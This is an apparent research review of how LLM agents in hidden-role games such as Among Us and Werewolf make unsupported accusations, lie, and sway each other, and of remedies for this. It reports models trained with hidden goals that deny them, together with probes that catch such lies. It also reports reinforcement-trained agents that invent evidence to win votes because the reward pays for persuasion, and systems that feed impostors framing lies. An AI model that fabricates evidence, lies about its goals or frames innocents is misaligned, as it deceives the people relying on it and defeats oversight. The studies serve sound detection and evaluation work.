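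The contrast with the Duck's simple falsehoods is partly due to the game, because a lone Duck has nobody to bluff with and seldom has to keep up a story for more than one meeting. But a partner alone is not enough. The impostors in *Lies We Can See* played in pairs, yet the judge found only one planned sacrifice of a teammate in 192 games.

Some of the difference is probably also due to newer models. Patel compares old and new models under the same rules, and the new ones are clearly stronger. But the ratings cover both teams, and in *Lies We Can See* the models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crew. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better reasoning as crew.

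The measures also differ. Yuan and colleagues check every claim they can, while Patel describes games that stood out. Patel's games show that current models can sustain a joint bluff, but not how often they do. A count of false statements could also miss much of the skill involved, since both plays relied on accusing somebody who was evil. To separate the effects, researchers could have GPT-6 Astra play the Duck in the six-player game and the older models play Clocktower, then check the claims in both games the same way.

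### The same words from either side

The Goose reported seeing Diana alive after her death, which is the same kind of false claim the Duck made about Eve. Yuan and colleagues' program labels the Goose's statement a spatial hallucination and the Duck's a deception only because they were on different teams.

A Duck can make honest mistakes too, since it runs on the same kind of model as the Geese and receives the same kind of record of what it has seen. If it makes mistakes as often as the Geese misstate locations and sightings (15.1%), more than half of its false claims could be mistakes. The comparison is rough because the Duck's figure also covers other types of claim.

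These rates also suggest that a false statement is weak evidence that a player is a Duck. Suppose four Geese and one Duck each make the same number of claims, and 15% of the Geese's claims and 26% of the Duck's are false. The Duck then makes about 30% of the false claims, compared with 20% of all claims.

Accusations without evidence give listeners even less to check. Dev and Frank could both have said "It's Elif, she's been so quiet", and the facts about Elif would be the same, but Dev would have been mistaken and Frank would have been lying. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* labels statements by what the speaker privately knew at the time, so it would label these two differently. Frank knew the accusation was false, while Dev knew nothing that could confirm it or rule it out. This method works for accusations once a researcher knows the roles, but it does not show whether an agent that misreports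 its own movements has misread its record or is lying about it.

### What a probe can distinguish

A lie differs from a mistake in what the speaker believes, so some researchers look for the difference inside the model. They use probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, and trained probes on up to 152,980 of them to detect statements that the model believes to be false.

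In an ordinary game, most lies come from impostors. A probe could therefore appear to detect lies when it had only learned to recognise a prompt that assigns the impostor role. To prevent this, the Among Us part of FIBS contains equal numbers of true and false statements from each side, with 1,616 in each group:

| Speaker | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Made in normal play | All written under an instruction to state a falsehood |
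| Impostor | 313 made in normal play, 1,303 under an instruction to tell the truth or confess | Made in normal play |

A judge model checked each statement twice against what the speaker knew, and the researchers kept the statement only if the two verdicts agreed. In one of the false crew statements, an innocent player accuses Blue of using a vent, which only impostors can do, although the player's record showed only Blue walking to another room and apparently doing a task. In one of the true impostor statements, an agent that has just killed Red suggests that everyone discuss who was where. The agent calls this misleading in its private reasoning, but the suggestion contains no false claim. The probes are therefore meant to detect false statements from either side, not the intention to mislead.

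Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes mainly outside hidden-role games. The test most like the case of Dev and Frank used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to pursue it, so its denial was a lie, while the other's was true. Without the models' reasoning, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure. The probe scored a random lie higher than a random honest denial 99.5% of the time. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

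Among the eight models with hidden goals, the corresponding figure was above 90% for five but only 63% for the worst. Further tests on that model suggested that it did not always believe it had the goal it had been trained to pursue, in which case the probe had no such belief to detect. A simpler method did about as well overall. It appends the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares how likely the model is to answer "No" and "Yes".

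These results show that a model's activations can distinguish a lie from an honest statement when the words are the same, but not that a probe can distinguish a lie from a mistake, because every false crew statement in the Among Us data was deliberate. Hollinsworth and colleagues also treat a model as believing whatever its prompt clearly states, so a Goose that misread a clear record of its own movements would count as lying.

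A baseless accusation by a crew member is different again, because Dev doesn't believe Elif is innocent but has no good grounds for believing she is guilty. Researchers could test this case by having an agent say "I think it's Elif" as an impostor, as a crew member with no evidence and as a crew member that has misread its record, with the same public discussion each time. A probe that could tell lies from mistakes would score only the impostor's accusation as a lie, whereas the other players in a meeting have only the words to go on. Anyone could run this test on an open-weight model, but testing GPT or Claude would require the developer's access to the activations.

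## How do other agents react to an unsupported accusation?

Dev had no evidence against Elif, yet the agents voted her out after he accused her. His accusation may have changed the others' minds, or they may have been ready to vote her out anyway. To find out which happened, researchers need to know what a listener believed just before and just after the accusation.

### How far one accusation moves a listener

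Yang and colleagues measured these reactions in their recorded Werewolf games. For each of the 1,224 suspicions and accusations, they picked one or two surviving village-side players and had a language model take each player's place. The model read everything the player had seen so far and rated both the accuser and the target from −3 (village-side) to +3 (wolf-side). It then read the suspicion or accusation, along with its earlier ratings, and reported how far its belief about each had shifted, again from −3 to +3.

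On average across 40 configurations of open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, a werewolf's direct accusation raised listeners' suspicion of the target by 0.74 points and lowered their suspicion of the werewolf by 0.34. A villager's accusation had somewhat larger effects, raising suspicion of the target by 0.98 and lowering suspicion of the villager by 0.51.

The listener's existing opinion of the accuser mattered more than the accuser's actual team. The table shows the average shifts for soft suspicions and direct accusations combined. "Trusted" accusers are those the listener had rated −3 or −2, and "distrusted" accusers are those rated +2 or +3. The closed models are the six that Yang and colleagues tested in a smaller, preliminary experiment.

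| Accuser | Listener's earlier view | Target, open models | Target, closed models | Accuser, open models | Accuser, closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | Trusted | +0.94 | +0.63 | −0.51 | −0.39 |
| Villager | Neutral | +0.71 | +0.35 | −0.57 | −0.08 |
| Villager | Distrusted | +0.33 | −0.46 | −0.56 | +1.14 |
| Werewolf | Trusted | +0.96 | +0.81 | −0.52 | −0.55 |
| Werewolf | Neutral | +0.53 | +0.05 | −0.40 | +0.43 |
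| Werewolf | Distrusted | +0.14 | −0.62 | −0.14 | +0.87 |

The open models followed a trusted werewolf as readily as a trusted villager. Even when they distrusted a werewolf, its accusation slightly raised their suspicion of the target. In models with at least 30 billion parameters, however, an accusation by a distrusted werewolf lowered suspicion of the target by 0.12 and raised suspicion of the werewolf by 0.47, while models with up to 4 billion parameters moved 0.30 towards the accusation.

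The closed models were much harder to fool. After a werewolf directly accused someone, their suspicion of the target fell by 0.13 on average and their suspicion of the werewolf rose by 0.50. But they too believed a werewolf they already trusted. When a villager they wrongly distrusted accused someone, their suspicion of that villager rose by 1.14, the largest shift in the table. An innocent player in that position attracts more suspicion by speaking up, even with good evidence.

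For these figures, the model saw its earlier rating and reported a shift from it, rather than giving a second rating. It may therefore have anchored on the earlier rating, and a player already at +3 could still receive a shift of +1. Yang and colleagues chose this method so that the model would focus on the new message instead of reassessing the whole game, but they did not compare it with asking for two separate ratings.

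More importantly, they did not sort the accusations by the evidence behind them. They sorted them by truth, which made little difference when the listener trusted the accuser. Among the open models, false accusations by trusted werewolves moved the target by +0.97 and true ones by +0.89. A werewolf that accuses a villager knows the target is innocent, so these listeners accepted many accusations made in bad faith. But a werewolf can still point to a real vote or contradiction, so nobody knows yet whether the same listeners would discount an accusation like Dev's, which came with no evidence.

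### Does accusing somebody make the accuser look innocent?

People also seem to trust a person more for accusing somebody else. In four experiments by the psychologists Derek Rucker and Anthony Pratkanis (*Projection as an Interpersonal Influence Tactic*, 2001), an accusation made participants blame the target more and the accuser less, even when they had reason to doubt the accuser's motives.

A small effect of this kind can be reasonable. If innocent players accuse the right person more often than impostors do, an accusation is weak evidence that the speaker is innocent. In the earlier example where innocent and guilty players accused equally often, the probability that Dev was the impostor fell from 25% to 23% after he named Elif. The open models' shift of −0.34 for werewolves went in the wrong direction, but it can't be converted into a probability, so it is hard to say how excessive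 it was.

Talking assertively may be less useful to impostors than this suggests. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, gave models a questionnaire about how they would act in various decisions, then had them play Werewolf. The werewolves won 45% of games in the two set-ups where models with more accommodating answers played them, and 10% in two others where more assertive models did. One possible reason is that a werewolf attracts more scrutiny by pushing an accusation than by going along with another player's. But each set-up had only 20 games, and the models playing the villagers changed as well. The questionnaire also didn't measure how often a model accused anyone.

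### Does wording matter?

Listeners might react to how an accusation sounds. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a version of Werewolf where an agent first chooses what to say in a fixed format, such as a recommendation that player 2 vote against player 1. A model then puts it into ordinary language. This let the researchers change the wording without changing the accusation or the reasons for it.

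Researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed each day many times, for 4,335 replays in all. In some replays, one player used a simpler or richer vocabulary. In others, it was blunt or friendly ("let's stick together on this one"). None of this changed how reliable the other players considered the speaker. Vocabulary shifted these ratings by at most about 0.03 points on a ten-point scale.

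Rewriting in simpler or richer language each changed about four percentage points more of the other players' votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Replays with no rewriting changed 14% to 16% of these votes because the model does not always give the same answer. A researcher who compared one original game with one altered game could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

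Li and colleagues used a single DeepSeek model for all the players and deliberately kept the speaker's certainty the same, but certainty may matter more than politeness. In the games Yang and colleagues studied, direct accusations by villagers moved the open models' view of the target twice as far as soft suspicions did (0.98 against 0.49), although players who accuse directly may also have better reasons.

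An emphatic claim can be less persuasive than a plain one. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer questions, then told them that four other models had all given the same wrong answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models switched to that answer on 22.8% of the questions they had got right. This fell to 18.6% when the other models stressed how certain they were, and rose to 24.9% when the other models added a one-line reason.

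The reason supported a wrong answer, so it can't have been a good one. "It's Elif, she's been so quiet" may likewise persuade a few more listeners than "It's Elif" alone, though it offers no more evidence. Researchers could test this with the replay method by rerunning Dev's meeting with the accusation as he made it, with the reason removed, with a real sighting in its place, and with no accusation at all. The effect of a baseless accusation would be the difference in votes against Elif between the first and last versions, beyond the usual variation between replays.

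### When several players repeat one accusation

Suppose Dev accuses Elif in a slightly larger game without having seen anything, and three other players who have seen nothing either repeat the accusation. Dev's accusation is strictly unsupported, but the other three count as testimony-derived, as do 43.4% of all accusations in the games by Yuan and colleagues. Only 25% of the accusations in this meeting are therefore strictly unsupported, although none of the four players had any evidence.

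Another player who hears the accusations has narrowed the suspects down to four, so she gives Elif a 25% probability of being guilty, or odds of 1 to 3. She treats an accusation as doubling the odds. If she takes the four accusations as independent, the odds rise to 16 to 3, a probability of 84%. If she realises that three of the players only repeated what Dev said, she doubles the odds once, to 2 to 3, which gives 40%. If she also remembers that Dev admitted seeing nobody, she should stay at 25%.

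Models often treat repetition as confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models news reports containing false claims about invented people, so the models had almost no other information to rely on. Phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 21% of the claims when it saw one report and 90% when it saw three identical copies from different outlets. For the smaller Llama 3.2, the share rose from 6% to 71%. Adding a note that all the copies came from a single wire story made no significant difference to either model.

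Gemini 2.5 Pro was more discerning about identical copies, which did not significantly raise its acceptance of a claim. When a note said that the copies shared one source, it accepted none of the claims. But it accepted every claim that three outlets reported in different words, and still accepted 36% when a note identified those reports as rewrites of one story.

Differently worded reports most closely match what happens in a meeting, where players repeat an accusation in their own words. Listeners aren't told where the accusation came from, but they can work it out from the discussion by checking who spoke first and what that player had seen. Even if they notice the shared origin, they may still give the repeated accusation too much weight. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that over-credit several publications from the same clinical trial, even though they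 can recognise that the publications belong together.

Ignoring every repeated accusation would be equally wrong. If Anna names Elif after Dev does, but also thinks Elif's route sounds suspicious, she adds some evidence of her own. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much such agreement is worth when each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are exact copies.

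They also tested recent models on problems where the prompt stated how closely the reports were related. When the reports were copies, Claude Haiku 5.5 came closer to the correct probability if told to count each source once, which suggests it had been over-counting them. The same instruction made it less accurate when the reports were independent.

Agents can also share an error without repeating each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the mistakes of ten open-weight models acting as judges. Even when all ten agreed, their verdict was worth only about as much as one from 3.5 independent judges. With the same correlation, four judges would be worth about 2.5. The correlation may well be higher in a game where one model plays the whole crew. If that model tends to suspect quiet players, four agents could each decide that Elif is guilty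 before anyone has said so, and their agreement would look like four independent judgements.

### Cascades and conformity

Repetition can mislead a group even when every player reasons well, which economists call an information cascade. Suppose only Elif and Frank are still suspects, and every other player has a private clue that points to the guilty one two times out of three. These players take turns naming a suspect without describing their clues. Dev and then Anna name Elif, because both their clues point to her.

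Carla's clue points to Frank, but she can infer that Dev and Anna both had clues against Elif. Two clues outweigh one, so Elif is still the likelier culprit at 67%. Carla therefore names Elif too, and nobody learns about her clue. This leaves every later player in the same position, so they will all name Elif whatever their own clues show.

Once five players have named Elif, a listener who treated their statements as independent would be 97% confident that they were right. But the statements reflect only two clues, which justify 80% confidence, so one in five such cascades settles on the wrong person, however many players join. A cascade that starts with Dev's remark about silence is even less reliable, because it begins with no clue.

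Players could prevent cascades by describing their evidence. If Carla says that she saw Frank leave storage, the next speaker can weigh the sighting, whether or not Carla then accuses Elif. Cascades are therefore a greater danger in meetings where agents mostly exchange names and verdicts.

Experiments suggest that models also give too much weight to other people's choices when evidence is unreliable. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompts stated how reliable each was. A weight of 1 means that a model uses evidence exactly as probability theory requires. When clues and advisers were right 55% of the time, the models gave their own clue a weight of 0.81 and the advisers' decisions more than 1.55. At 67% or 70% reliability, they gave both too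 little weight.

The first case is closer to a hidden-role game, where most clues are weak. An agent with a slight reason to suspect Frank might drop that suspicion because two others have accused Elif. These models are more than a year old, though, and newer ones may weigh the evidence better.

Hussain and Nielbo found the same pattern with questions of fact. One wrong peer reversed 11.2% of the models' correct answers on MMLU, about half as many as four peers did. On SimpleQA, which asks for specific facts and isn't multiple choice, one peer reversed 42.5% and four reversed 71.0%. Models gave in to peers most often on subjects where they were least accurate. A model can rework a mathematics problem, but it can't check a date it only half remembers, just as a Goose that has met nobody can't check who killed Ben.

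When one of the four peers gave the correct answer, the models switched less often, on 15.3% of the MMLU questions instead of 22.8%. Carla's report about Frank might have had the same effect in the meeting on the ship, where the vote against Elif was close.

More accurate models kept their correct answers more often in these tests, but models with more active parameters did not. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), however, found that larger models conformed less, most clearly when they reasoned before answering. In both studies, the other models had no reason to lie. A player who knows there is an impostor in the game ought to be more careful, and the closed models' response to distrusted accusers suggests that some models are.

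Early choices can also influence a much larger group. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of agents recommend songs one at a time, based on titles and lyrics. Some populations could see how many recommendations each song already had. They repeated this eight times for each of 13 models, with 720 agents each time. For 12 of the models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. When the songs were also sorted by popularity, this was true of all 13 models.

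The agents' choices moved further from their independent judgement than people's had in a similar experiment with real music, and their cascades corrected themselves less. The comparison is rough because the songs and the task were different. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result. But even a group that corrects itself needs time to do so, and there is very little time in a game with one or two meetings.

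### From talk to votes

A change in belief affects the game only if it changes a vote, and an agent may vote against the belief it states. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) includes a sample game of Mini-Mafia with three players left. Diana, the detective, correctly reports that she investigated Bob and that he is the mafioso. Bob calls her claim "suspiciously convenient" and says he will vote against her. Alice replies that Bob sounds defensive and that she is leaning towards believing Diana. Alice then votes against Diana, and the mafia wins.

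The only evidence Bob offered was the timing of Diana's claim, and judging by what Alice said, he hadn't convinced her. This is only one game, but it shows why researchers who measure agents' beliefs can't assume that votes will match them.

Yuan and colleagues report that the players voted out the Duck 75.2% of the time after meetings in which it told a lie that contradicted the log. They present this as a failure because the evidence against the Duck existed in principle. But the Geese can't see the log, so they could not have disproved many of these lies.

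The figure may also be too low. It is 86.8% for GPT-5.5 crews and 80.4% for Gemini crews, but 58.4% for Claude crews. Claude's average is low because of two pairings at 46.7% each, where games in which the Duck made no checkable claims were probably counted as zero. The same seems to have happened with the Duck's rate of false claims. Claude's crew reached 81.7% against GPT's Duck, where this problem hardly arises. Without the two low pairings, the average across the remaining seven is 83%.

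Whichever figure is right, it does not show that players voted the Duck out because of the lie. Across all the games, 69.1% of the players voted out were Ducks, whether or not they had lied. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the earlier figure also counts meetings where nobody was voted out, but they are close enough that the votes may have had another cause, such as a witness seeing the Duck near the body.

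Suspicion may also come before the lie. The Duck is instructed to speak up when it is a suspect and to describe its route and tasks. A Duck that three players have already accused will therefore make more claims about where it was, and some of them will be false. The players may then vote it out for the reason they already had. To tell whether the lie raised suspicion, researchers would have to check whether accusations against the Duck became more common after its first false claim in each meeting.

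## What reduces unsupported accusations?

Researchers have tried to make agents more careful by checking their speeches, giving them a record of whom to suspect and changing how they are rewarded in training. They counted false statements, votes and wins, but none of them measured whether the share of accusations that were unsupported fell. Yuan and colleagues measured that share but did not try to lower it. The results of the attempted remedies can still suggest which ones might have stopped Dev from accusing Elif, and what the drawbacks might have been.

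### Checking a speech before anyone hears it

A program that tracks every player's position can check what an agent is about to say. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) describes such a check built into AmongUs-X, a text version of Among Us with five to seven players and one or two impostors. Twenty-one models played a total of 8,718 games.

AmongUs-X first changes how agents remember the game. In the older version it builds on, agents often mentioned rooms they had never visited, or reported things they had only heard in meetings as if they had seen them. Now each crew member fills in a short form after every action, listing who is in the room, where it has been, how suspicious each player seems, its current task and any crime it witnessed. The program shows the agent this form again on its next turn, and keeps what the agent observed separate from what other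 players claimed.

Before a speech reaches the meeting, a validator searches it for certain kinds of statement and adds up their points:

| Statement | Points |
|---|---|
| Reports a killing the speaker witnessed | +20 |
| Reports a player using a vent, which the speaker witnessed | +18 |
| Gives an alibi that the speaker's own record confirms | +12 |
| Questions an impossible route, or offers to do a task that proves innocence | +10 each |
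| Argues from distances or from the crew's task progress | +8 each |
| Reports another sighting | +5 |
| Admits not knowing, if nothing above applies | +2 |
| Agrees or suggests skipping the vote, if nothing above applies | +1 each |
| Argues "I was in room A, so you weren't in room B" | −20 |
| Mentions the game's software or, for an impostor, gives itself away | −50 each |
| Makes a claim about a room the speaker never visited | −100 |

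If the total is negative, the agent must try again. After two more attempts, the program accepts the best of the three versions. The positive scores add up to less than 100, so a speech that makes a claim about an unvisited room always has a negative total.

Dev's speech would pass the validator. He truthfully said that he had been in the medical bay and had seen nobody, which might earn him 2 points, and he would lose no points for calling Elif quiet. If he had claimed to have seen Elif in storage, he would have lost 100 points. The validator therefore stops agents from inventing evidence, but not from accusing somebody without any.

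It can also block a sound argument. Anna might work out from other players' alibis that Frank was not in the engine room. If she said so without having been there herself, she would lose 100 points and have to rephrase her argument or drop it.

With the validator on, the share of crew statements containing hallucinations, such as claims about unvisited rooms, fell from 26.3% to 7.8%. The share that only repeated other players fell from 24.9% to 8.4%, and the share that presented hearsay as first-hand observation fell from 2.8% to 0.4%.

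It is unclear how much of this came from the validator alone. In games between different models, it sent back only about 6% to 9% of speeches, which seems far too few to explain the 18.5-point fall in hallucinations. It also does not penalize repetition, and even gives a point for agreeing. The test may have used models that made more mistakes than average, or the two versions may have differed in other ways.

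In a separate test of memory, hallucinations appeared in 59.8% of statements when agents had no memory, 64.5% when they wrote free-form notes, and 7.8% in the full system. Free-form notes therefore did not reduce hallucinations. The two high figures suggest that those versions also lacked other parts of the system, so the test does not show how much the form contributed.

The system also makes impostors better liars. After each killing, it picks a plausible room for the impostor to claim as an alibi. At the meeting, it offers three kinds of lie, including framing a crew member with an invented motive. With the validator on, 54.6% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, up from 17.8% without it. Mirakhor wanted to measure skilful deception without interference from obvious blunders, but a system meant to reduce baseless accusations would not suggest them to players.

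### Hearing the facts before the accusations

The staged debate in AmongUs-X addresses Dev's mistake more directly. In the first round, players report where they were and what they saw, and may not accuse anyone. In the second, they compare these reports, make accusations and answer questions. In the third, they say how they intend to vote and may not make new accusations. The program also gives each speaker instructions that suit its evidence, so a player with no strong evidence mainly describes its own movements.

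In such a meeting, Dev could at first have said only that he was alone in the medical bay. Everyone would have heard Carla say she had seen Frank, and Frank say he had been in the engine room, before anyone could name Elif. The rule delays suspicions but lets players share everything they know. But Dev could still have accused Elif in the second round, and Mirakhor does not report how many accusations had a basis.

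The thesis reports that removing the staged debate lowered ejection accuracy by 21.6 points, from 76.2% to 54.5%. However, a chart of the same test shows a much smaller effect, with the crew's ejection success rate at 40.2% with the debate and 33.3% without it. Crews skipped 37.3% of votes with the debate and 47.3% without it. If these are all shares of meetings, crews that voted somebody out were right about 64% of the time with the debate and 63% without it. In that case, the debate made crews more willing to vote somebody out but barely improved their accuracy.

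Win rates are not enough to determine which remedies work. Mirakhor rated each model separately as crew and as impostor, based on how often it won against other models. The crew ratings correlated strongly (0.81) with how accurately a model identified the impostors. The impostor ratings correlated only weakly (0.22) with deception, measured as the fall in the crew's suspicion of the impostor during a meeting. In games where one model played every seat, meetings increased the crew's suspicion of the impostors, on average, for each of the 21 models. When impostors won these games, they did so mostly by killing efficiently and surviving.

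The crew ratings also correlated strongly (0.83) with how closely crew members agreed on a target. Crew members might agree because they weighed the same evidence or because they repeated the same name, and the ratings cannot distinguish between the two.

### Keeping a record of whom to suspect

An agent might make fewer baseless accusations if it had a running estimate of everyone's role. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, tested this in nine-player Werewolf with three werewolves, a seer, a hunter, three ordinary villagers and a witch, who can poison one player. A separate program estimates the probability that each player holds each role, using only what the agent itself could know. After each claim, vote or death, it updates the estimate:

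new log-odds = old log-odds + weight of the event × direction × credibility of the source

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the direction shows whether the event makes a role more or less likely. An ordinary villager starts with a 37.5% probability that Elif is a werewolf, since three of the other eight players are. Suppose a player claims to be the seer and says Elif is a werewolf, an event with a weight of 1. The probability rises to 57% if the villager gives the speaker a credibility of 0.8, but only to 42% if the credibility is 0.2.

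The agent sees a summary of these estimates, such as a list of its top suspects, but makes its own decisions. In 200 pairs of games with matching random seeds, the village won 20.5% of games without the estimates and 39.0% with them. In 58 pairs, the village won only the game with the estimates, and in 21 it won only the game without them.

Gao and colleagues do not conclude that better beliefs caused the improvement. Agents chose the program's top suspect only about 21% of the time. That average understates how much the village used the estimates, because it includes werewolves, whose top suspects are usually their own partners. The rate was 37% when only the village had estimates and 9% when only the werewolves had them. An agent might also use the estimates to rule somebody out, which this rate would not reflect.

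The village won 31.3% of games when only the werewolves had estimates, but 25.3% when only the village had them. If the estimates worked by helping players identify werewolves, the village should have won more often when it had them. The werewolves may have played differently in a way that made them easier to catch. But there were only 150 games of each kind, so the gap could also be due to chance.

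In the comparison games, agents without estimates received prompts that kept the same belief-oriented structure with its contents removed. They may have played worse because the prompts were odd rather than because they lacked information. Gao and colleagues leave comparing them with prompts designed without beliefs to later work.

The estimates were also not very informative. When only the village had them, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, against about 37.5% for a random choice. The program gave actual werewolves a probability only about four percentage points higher than it gave other players. Unsurprisingly, pressing agents to follow such weak estimates did not help. In two sets of 80 games, stronger instructions raised the match with the estimates from 25% to 28%, while the village's win rate went from 41.2% to 36.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

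The closest thing to an unsupported accusation in this study is the witch's decision to poison a player. Without estimates, witches used their poison 29 times in 200 games and hit an innocent player 22 times. With estimates, they used it 11 times and hit an innocent player 4 times. They poisoned 7 werewolves in each case, so the extra caution did not reduce their correct choices. These numbers are small, and the study did not measure whether agents also became more careful about what they said.

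Other records track what players have said about one another. *Revac* (Arya, Anish and Ranjan, 2026) describes an agent that won a Mafia competition. The agent keeps a profile of each player and a graph of who has accused, defended or voted against whom, which can reveal two players who keep protecting each other. But the graph does not record whether an accuser had a reason. In one example, the agent tells a player "your silence is deafening" and threatens to vote against them unless they reveal their role. Arya and colleagues tested the agent's reasoning on only 13 prepared cases and did not measure whether its accusations had support.

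### Rewarding agents for being right

Developers can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to play as crew in a simplified Among Us. Between messages, they prompted each crew member to say whom it would vote for, and they used the answers to train listening and speaking separately.

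Training for listening penalizes the model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to the true impostor. Suppose Anna has four suspects and no evidence. If she gives each of them 25%, her penalty is always 1.39. If she gives Elif 70% and the others 10% each, her average penalty is 1.82, because Elif is the impostor only a quarter of the time. Unlike tests that encourage models to guess, this penalty teaches an agent to stay unsure when it knows nothing. But it applies only to the agent's beliefs, so the agent can still say something it doesn't believe.

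The reward for speaking is the change in the probability that crew members assign to the true impostor, added up across the crew. Suppose Frank is the impostor, and Carla's report about him raises that probability from 25% to 40% for each of three listeners. If nobody else's belief changes, she earns 0.45. She would earn the same amount for an invented sighting that persuaded them equally well.

A little algebra shows what this reward encourages. Suppose an accusation raises a listener's belief in the accused by d and lowers it by d/3 for each of the other three suspects. If the accuser is right with probability p, its average reward from that listener is:

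p × d − (1 − p) × d/3 = d(4p − 1)/3

If the agent accuses at random, p is 1/4 and the average reward is zero, so this reward neither encourages nor discourages baseless accusations. If p is 0.4, the average reward is 0.2d, and the agent earns more the more it sways the listener. An agent with a slight but genuine suspicion therefore gains by exaggerating its evidence.

Sarkar and colleagues report that their trained crew members often named the impostor and described relevant movements, but that they also often "simply make up evidence" to get enough votes. Crews trained with both the listening penalty and the speaking reward won about twice as often as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the improvement came from the listening penalty. The researchers did not count how much of the evidence was real, and they leave training for truthfulness to future work.

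### Rewarding agents for winning

A simpler reward depends only on which side wins. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, used this reward to train Qwen3 models on Werewolf and two word games with hidden roles. They first taught each model to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won, then used reinforcement learning. The four-billion-parameter model's win rate against a larger model rose from 33% to 57% after imitation and to 81% after 180 steps of reinforcement learning. In three games it had not trained on, its win rate rose from 39% to 54%.

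The table shows how this model's behaviour changed, in percent. All rows except the first also include the three games not used in training.

| Behaviour | Before training | After imitation | 180 steps | 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew votes for an impostor, training games | 41 | 63 | 82 | 91 |
| Crew speeches that call for a vote | 2 | 8 | 32 | 14 |
| Crew speeches that cite evidence | 22 | 14 | 19 | 18 |
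| Speeches that nearly copy an earlier one | 19 | 19 | 43 | 24 |
| Impostor speeches that accuse a known innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| Impostor speeches that state a known falsehood | 20 | 13 | 8 | 7 |

The crew voted much more accurately, at least partly because players shared real information. Seers revealed what they had learned in the night in 35% of their speeches after imitation and in 63% at step 180. Rewarding wins can therefore encourage agents to share evidence when it helps their side.

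But the crew cited evidence no more often than before training, while calls for a vote and copied speeches became much more common. In one game, the seer said it felt suspicious that two players were pushing for Shirley to be targeted. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated the accusation word for word, and all four voted out a werewolf. Under the strict definition, none of the three repeated accusations would count as unsupported.

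The evidence figures also don't measure whether the cited events happened or pointed to the accused. A language model marked speeches that cited a specific vote, clue or death, and a program checked only that the quoted words appeared in the speech. He and colleagues read a sample of 40 labels, eight of which were for citing evidence or reasoning about another player's mind. Only about six of those eight were correct.

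Training impostors to win led them to state fewer outright falsehoods but more often accuse players they knew to be innocent. Such accusations are hard to disprove from the game's record. The change probably did not make them better impostors in general. Against a model they had not played against in training, they won 37.5% of games both before training and after 180 steps of reinforcement learning. Between steps 180 and 240, they accused innocent players even more often, but their win rate fell.

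Longer training also made speeches more formulaic. In the training games, the share of speeches that reused a template from another game rose from 9% after imitation to 18% at step 240. One of the templates was "I'm leaning toward [name]", an accusation that could be made against any player.

Training on wins does not always work either. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also rewarded individual players only for their side's victory. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. He and colleagues used a different model and opponents, and started from a model that had already learned to imitate winners, which may explain the different results.

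Rewarding a model for identifying werewolves gave steadier results. Zhang and colleagues scored its answers from 0 to 1, giving credit for finding werewolves and deducting for naming innocent players. During training, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day of a game and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. The larger gain on the third day suggests that the model learned to use the evidence that builds up during a game, rather than just to guess better. But the test measured only how well the model identified werewolves, and a model that does this well may still accuse somebody on the first day.

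Training could also make listeners harder to mislead. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to detect deception in Avalon, and the best version matched Claude Opus 5.5 on 25 new games. Better listeners would limit the damage from unsupported accusations, but agents would be just as likely to make them.

### What silence costs

The surest way to prevent unsupported accusations is to forbid agents from accusing anyone they have not seen do something suspicious, but this would also block some correct accusations. Suppose crew members who have seen nothing suspicious make 60 accusations, and 30% are correct. The rule would prevent 42 wrong accusations and 18 correct ones.

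If a correct accusation benefits the crew by g and a wrong one harms it by h, accusing someone is worthwhile when the probability of being right is greater than h/(g + h). If the benefit and harm are equal, the accuser needs to be more than 50% sure. At 30%, accusing is worthwhile only if the harm is less than about 43% of the benefit. The harm can change within a game, since a wrong vote with four players alive can let the impostor win after one more kill.

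Agents can often avoid this choice by sharing facts without naming a suspect. Dev's report that he was alone in the medical bay could help others check an alibi, whereas his remark about Elif only gave Frank something to agree with. An agent with a weak suspicion could also say how weak it is and explain the reason for it. A remedy that made agents withhold such reports would lower the share of accusations that are unsupported, but the crew would have less information to reason from.

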